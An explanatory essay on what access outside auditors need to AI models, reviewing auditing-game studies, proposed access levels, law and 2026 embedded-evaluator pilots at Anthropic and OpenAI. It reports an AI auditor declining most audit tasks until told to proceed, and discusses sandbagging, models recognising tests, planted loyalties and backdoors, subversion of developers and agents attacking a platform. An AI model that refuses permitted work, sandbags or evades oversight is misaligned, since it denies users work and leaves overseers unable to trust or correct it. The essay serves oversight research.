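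Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked GPT-6 Astra to find a relationship planted in networks of up to 38,401 weights that predicted deaths after a brain haemorrhage. With a tool for running calculations, it found the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 runs with only the network's predictions. Without the tool, it became unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights, even though it could see them all. On these networks, success depended on the ability to calculate rather than on access to the weights.

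This doesn't apply directly to language models. The networks had at most 20 inputs, their outputs changed smoothly, and the auditor could request any number of predictions. The auditor could therefore map each network's behaviour closely from outside, which isn't possible when the input can be any text.

### False accusations

AuditBench contains no models without hidden quirks, so it doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a quirk that isn't there. It also allows ten guesses per model, which rewards an auditor for naming anything plausible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 batches of 50 answers from an ordinary Llama 70B model and asked whether that model had a hidden quirk. The auditor correctly reported none in only 8% of trials with one set of instructions to the model, and in about half with two others. Its typical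 false finding was that the model secretly wanted to maximise user engagement.

Nusrat and Nusrat's auditor had access to the weights but still had trouble recognizing healthy networks. Of five, it cleared two without being pressed for an answer and a third only tentatively. It wrongly accused a fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a query-only auditor also reported many doubtful problems. The study used 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, 24 of them with a planted flaw. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but 60% of the reported problems that could be checked failed the researchers' test. Many of these were real but very small effects. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without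 a planted flaw.

Here, false accusations were easy to catch, because a program could test each one with more queries. The planted flaw was also the first problem listed in 68 of the 69 successful runs. It is harder to check an accusation that a language model has a secret goal, because a few harmless answers don't disprove it. So an auditor should keep part of the query budget for testing its own accusations.

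### Planted flaws and unequal auditors

The results also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere, 2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways and found large differences in how easily white-box tools revealed the planted behaviour. These differences remained after accounting for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to detect from the model's internals, so experiments that use simple fine-tuning may overstate what white-box access can do.

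Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't have to reason about when to do it. A model that sandbagged without such training might need to plan in writing, which would give a black-box auditor evidence to find. It might also resist fine-tuning in ways that a password-locked model doesn't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether the benefits of tools in auditing games carry over to naturally occurring behaviour.

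Differences between auditors can outweigh differences in access. In the brain-haemorrhage study by Liu and Yang, one network was trained on records that left out some deaths among older women farmers. Using only the network's predictions, Astra found this group in all three runs. A weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, had the weights and the same calculation tool but missed the group in its one run. Astra initially declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks when it lacked the tool. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to choose reasonable assumptions and continue, it declined none of 24.

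Audit results also depend on whether the auditors know what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques never detected a planted loyalty until the auditors knew whom it served. If auditors with more access also receive better hints, the measured effect of access will include the effect of the hints.

### What a fair comparison would need

*Pando* shows that researchers can hold the number of queries fixed, but an experiment closer to a real audit would also let auditors choose their own queries. Each auditor would get the same budget, such as 1,000 queries, including any prompts sent by a helper or a white-box tool. Half of the models would be clean, and the researchers would score false accusations as well as discoveries. They would assign access to weights and to training data separately, and give every auditor the same hints. *Audit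 tools of the trade* (2026) uses part of this design by giving an automated auditor 60 turns while varying outside resources, such as code and past transcripts.

Such an experiment would need many models. Researchers would need about 390 independent audits at each level of access to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating audits of the same model adds less information than auditing different models. In the stroke study, the three runs on each flawed model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so the 72 runs gave only as much information as 24 independent ones. Giving the same models to auditors at every access level would reduce the number needed. This is easy with AI auditors but not with people, who would remember the answer from an earlier audit.

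Researchers could measure how many queries a type of access saves by repeating the experiment with different budgets. If auditors with gradients found as many flaws of a given kind with 100 queries as auditors without gradients found with 1,000, gradients would save 900 queries on that kind of flaw. The researchers would have to count computing time separately, because each gradient adds a backward pass to the query.

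## What access auditors get and what they ask for

Without results from such an experiment, people have argued about access mainly by asking what an audit is for. Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024, when outside auditors of leading proprietary models could do little more than send queries and read summary documents such as model cards.

### The case against black-box audits

They argue that nobody can test every possible input, so a black-box auditor has to rely on rules of thumb about which ones matter, and the results depend on that choice. A company that knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

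Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't test the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. If it comes from the filter, anyone who bypasses it reaches an unprotected model, and the auditor may never discover this weakness. They add that explanations of a model's behavior based on outputs alone are often unreliable.

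"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends that audit reports state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. It also recommends white-box and outside-the-box access for audits that need more scrutiny. One reason it gives is that gradient attacks find failures more reliably and with less effort than query-only attacks. This no longer seems to hold for jailbreaks, since Nasr and colleagues got better results from query-only searches. But a black-box auditor still can't fine-tune a model, edit its activations or read its training records.

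Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, disputed the paper's objections one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get, so her audits examine how a system treated actual people and don't depend on guesses about which inputs matter. In her view, auditors should decide whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find the cause. She thinks an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest, because they would have a reason to look for fixable ones. She isn't troubled by flawed reasoning inside a system as long as the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

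This approach works well for common harms to groups of people. Suppose a lender's records cover 5,000 decisions for each of two groups, with approval rates of 60% and 50%. The ten-point gap has a standard error of about one point, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But 10,000 records have only a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure, and an unreleased model has no records at all. The records come from the company, so O'Neil already has a form of outside-the-box access.

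### An audit as a test of one claim

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. They consider answers to queries direct evidence of what a system does, and evidence from other kinds of access less conclusive. Auditors can use the same tests on different systems, repeat them cheaply and run them before release. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, but think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

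One way to decide how much more access an audit needs is to treat the audit as a statistical test of a stated hypothesis. Whoever wants to overturn the starting hypothesis bears the burden of proof, as with a legal presumption.

The result of an audit can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the rules allow one failure in 10,000 requests, and an auditor finds none in 1,000 random queries. The model passes if the auditor has to prove that it breaks the limit, but not if the company has to prove that it complies, because a model exactly at the limit would have a 90% chance of producing no failures in 1,000 queries. The company would need about 30,000 queries without a failure to prove compliance. If the burden is on the auditor, two failures in 1,000 queries are enough to prove a violation, because a model at the limit would produce at least two less than 0.5% of the time.

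Stating a hypothesis also makes clear what evidence could count against it. An auditor with thirty thousand queries can refute a claim about how often a model fails, but would need evidence other than query results to refute the claim that the company followed its own safety procedures during training.

A further objection is that access does not guarantee useful results. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, takes up the question of how to make sure that outsiders' access produces them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The auditing games support this view, since the UK team that could read its models' activations still wrongly accused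 all three benign models.

### Proposed levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed standard names for different levels of access. They distinguish what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how long they have. Level AL1 combines black-box access, which only allows queries, with minimal information. AL2 combines grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's internals, with substantial information. AL3 combines white-box access, which includes activations, gradients and weights, with comprehensive information.

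Brundage and colleagues, writing in the same month, grade audits rather than access. Their assurance levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking meant to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who has the model's weights but only one week to work could rank high on the model-access part of the first scale and still be far from AAL-4.

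In May, Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that Brundage directs, made a more specific request. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists four kinds of access as a minimum: the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and activations. The list doesn't include a copy of the weights. Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to be able to steer a model to make it less aware of being tested if the company does so itself.

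Some of these requests are for access to run experiments that queries don't allow. For example, an auditor might want to delete a model's remarks about being tested and see whether it then behaves worse. This requires editing the model's reasoning partway through an answer, which ordinary interfaces don't permit.

Apollo Research also wants parity, meaning that outside evaluators get whatever access the company's own evaluators used. A company could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. The rule would adapt as testing methods change, but if a company's own evaluators only send queries, outsiders would only be able to send queries too.

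### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. The companies can sign the Act's code of practice to help show that they comply. According to Apollo Research, the code requires rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations that guard against models deliberately underperforming, and a safety margin for what the evaluations may have missed.

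The code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators than for outsiders. For in-house evaluators, "adequate access" includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for appropriate access without specifying what that means in practice. Apollo Research has asked for official guidelines on what counts as state-of-the-art access. Until such guidelines exist, a company and an outside evaluator can disagree about whether queries are enough.

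Older laws deal with narrower questions. Cen and Alur list a New York City law that requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before first use and every year after that. An auditor can test for this bias using past decisions, much as O'Neil does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. These audits check whether a company meets its legal duties, so the auditor also needs documents.

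### The pledges of September 2026

Before September 2026, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but there were exceptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of early versions to the launch of GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and confidential information on how it used and monitored AI. METR could publish non-public details only with the companies' approval.

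After OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A company's own staff may use a dangerous model long before customers can. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and on how it responds to warnings, which an outsider can't assess by querying the model.

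In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside auditors to work inside the leading AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant pledge as a commitment to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That description doesn't specify what the auditors could see, so a company could keep such a pledge while only letting them query its models.

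On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, as did Casper and Brundage. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent, control what they write and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
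- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should take a limited time and protect only critical interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that continues even after such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

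The last condition could cover anything from query access to model weights, depending on what those employees use. The letter excludes some sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Four days later, OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to check its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would examine whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the stated conditions and whether training rewards deception. This work requires documents and training records. For tests of safeguards against jailbreaks, OpenAI proposed "grey box access". It also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

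### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly matching those of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

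Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks, though a bank can't choose its regulator or end the examination.

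Redaction limited what readers could learn from the first results. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

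METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it, even though much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what it meant.

### OpenAI's November pilot

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The access it may give them includes model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. Each organisation gets the parts that OpenAI considers relevant to its assessment.

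Apollo Research has the longest stated assignment. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert developers' methods for aligning and controlling them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of this assignment and two of the others. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internals of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

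Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a fuller assessment should follow in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

| Evaluator | Access to models | Documents, data and staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's risk team | Internal systems and conversations with staff |
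| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Information from training runs |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run | Transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one internal one, with raw chains of thought | Selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |

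Transluce and METR can query models at OpenAI, and all the evaluators get documents or records. Only Goodfire's description clearly implies access to activations, since Goodfire's job is to analyse them. Apollo's description is unclear about whether its team can read a checkpoint's activations or only the outputs. None of the five descriptions includes output probabilities, gradients or a copy of the weights, although METR may get some of these through Anthropic's internal tools.

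The pilot removes some of the limits of a query-only audit. If a failure occurred three times in a million training runs, METR would need about a million new runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. With the transcripts, METR can search for those three cases directly, although it still needs a good judge to recognise them.

### Who may publish what

Apollo will publish two reports. One covers training incentives, and the other covers testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

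Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an employee mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record of the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

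Transluce controls what its report says, apart from requested redactions, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can tell whether a result is missing because a test wasn't run.

Goodfire does this work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may still make models safer, but it does less to inform the public when its main readers work for OpenAI.

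Critics accept that the evaluators are credible but say the access falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might reveal problems they hadn't thought to ask about. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

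OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims. Both accounts can be true, because an assessor with every transcript from one training run has deep access to that run but may know nothing about the next one.

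### What deeper access costs

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's monitoring and train away its safeguards. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights increases the risk of theft.

Activations can reveal weights too. In a typical layer, the model multiplies a list of input numbers by a grid of weights. If an auditor could record the inputs and outputs of a layer with 4,096 inputs, about 4,096 sufficiently different tokens would provide enough equations to solve for every weight. One long prompt could supply that many tokens, although rounding would make the recovered weights less exact. An interface that returned every layer's raw inputs and outputs would therefore not be much safer than letting auditors download the weights.

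Trade secrets are harder than model weights to protect with technical limits because they can be very short. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, but a useful fact about how the company trained it may fit in one sentence. Anthropic cites information about training and computing power as examples of what it won't publish. The redactions in METR's report suggest that the most sensitive documents may also be the ones an auditor needs most.

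Access can also make evaluators dependent on the company that grants it, and an evaluator working inside the company has more to lose than one who can keep testing from an ordinary account. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff who take part. A comment on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a LessWrong post, highlights the concern that evaluators could lose their API access if they spoke out.

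Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on auditors. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. The article adds that critics still see possible conflicts of interest and want stronger government regulation. A regulator with a legal right to access wouldn't have to worry about a company withdrawing it, but would still need people with the expertise to use it.

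### Deep access without a copy of the weights

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to limit these risks. The main technical one is "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor's code runs on the company's machines. An auditor who wants to train a probe, for example, writes a program that collects activations, trains the probe and scores a set of prompts. The company checks that the program doesn't try to copy the model and then runs it. The auditor receives the scores, but the activations and weights stay on the company's machines. Gradient attacks and fine-tuning can work the same way.

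The company can also limit how much data leaves its machines. If it caps results at one gigabyte, nobody can use them to extract more than 0.05% of the 2,000-gigabyte model above. That is ample for test scores, but it could be too little for a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for and wants to explore the raw activations.

When the company runs the auditor's test program, it can see the whole audit. It can read the test prompts before they run and could prepare the model for them. The auditor also has to trust that the company ran the program on the model that customers use. Auditors should therefore still run some tests through ordinary customer accounts.

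In an on-site room, auditors sit at the company's computers, run their own tests and change them as they learn, while the company controls what enters and leaves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols, and Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides. Working on site suits open-ended searches better than sending in finished programs, but auditors have to travel, and the company decides how many it admits.

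A third option is an interface for a single operation. For example, a company could let auditors steer the model's activations by a chosen amount and see only the resulting text. The interface should accept the auditor's own steering directions as well as the company's, because the auditor needs random directions for comparison.

Contracts have to provide protections that the technology can't. They can forbid evaluators from sharing secrets, set a deadline for redactions, and give evaluators the right to explain how the redactions weaken a report, as METR and Apollo are allowed to do. The public still can't check the redacted evidence, but a second evaluator with the same access could, which is one benefit of the open letter's request for several organisations.

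### Matching access to claims

An auditor who knows exactly what the company claims can ask for the access needed to test that claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing embedded audits to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Constantin reports that OpenAI also starts from safety claims, which it defines as specific assertions that evidence can test.

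Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence. The claims are that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that the company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Queries can help check the second claim, and also the fourth if they return the chain of thought. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires the company's internal logs.

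The table lists the minimum access needed to support each kind of claim. An auditor with that access may still lack the time, the skill or a reliable judge.

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can produce a certain failure | Queries | Finds and confirms one case |
| The model fails on fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary requests | Queries and a representative sample of real requests | Sees no failures in about 30,000 queries |
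| The system has treated two groups alike | Records of past decisions | Compares the groups' results |
| After a given prompt, a given sentence has a probability below one in ten million | Output probabilities | Calculates it in one forward pass instead of sampling about 30 million answers |
| A little training doesn't bring out a certain dangerous skill | Fine-tuning | Trains the model on good examples and tests it again |
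| The model's good test results don't depend on recognising the tests | Steering of activations, or complete logs of real use | Compares failure rates with and without steering, or in tests and real use |
| The model has no backdoor of a kind that current scanners can find | De facto white-box access | Runs the scanner on the company's machines |
| Training didn't reward subversion | Training data, reward records and checkpoints | Checks what training rewarded and how behaviour changed |
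| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Complete internal logs | Searches them and checks for gaps |
| Customers get the model that the auditor tested | Serving code and a way to confirm that it is the code in use | Traces requests to the model that answers them |
| No input can ever cause a certain failure | None known to be enough for a large model | Can only report how hard the search was |
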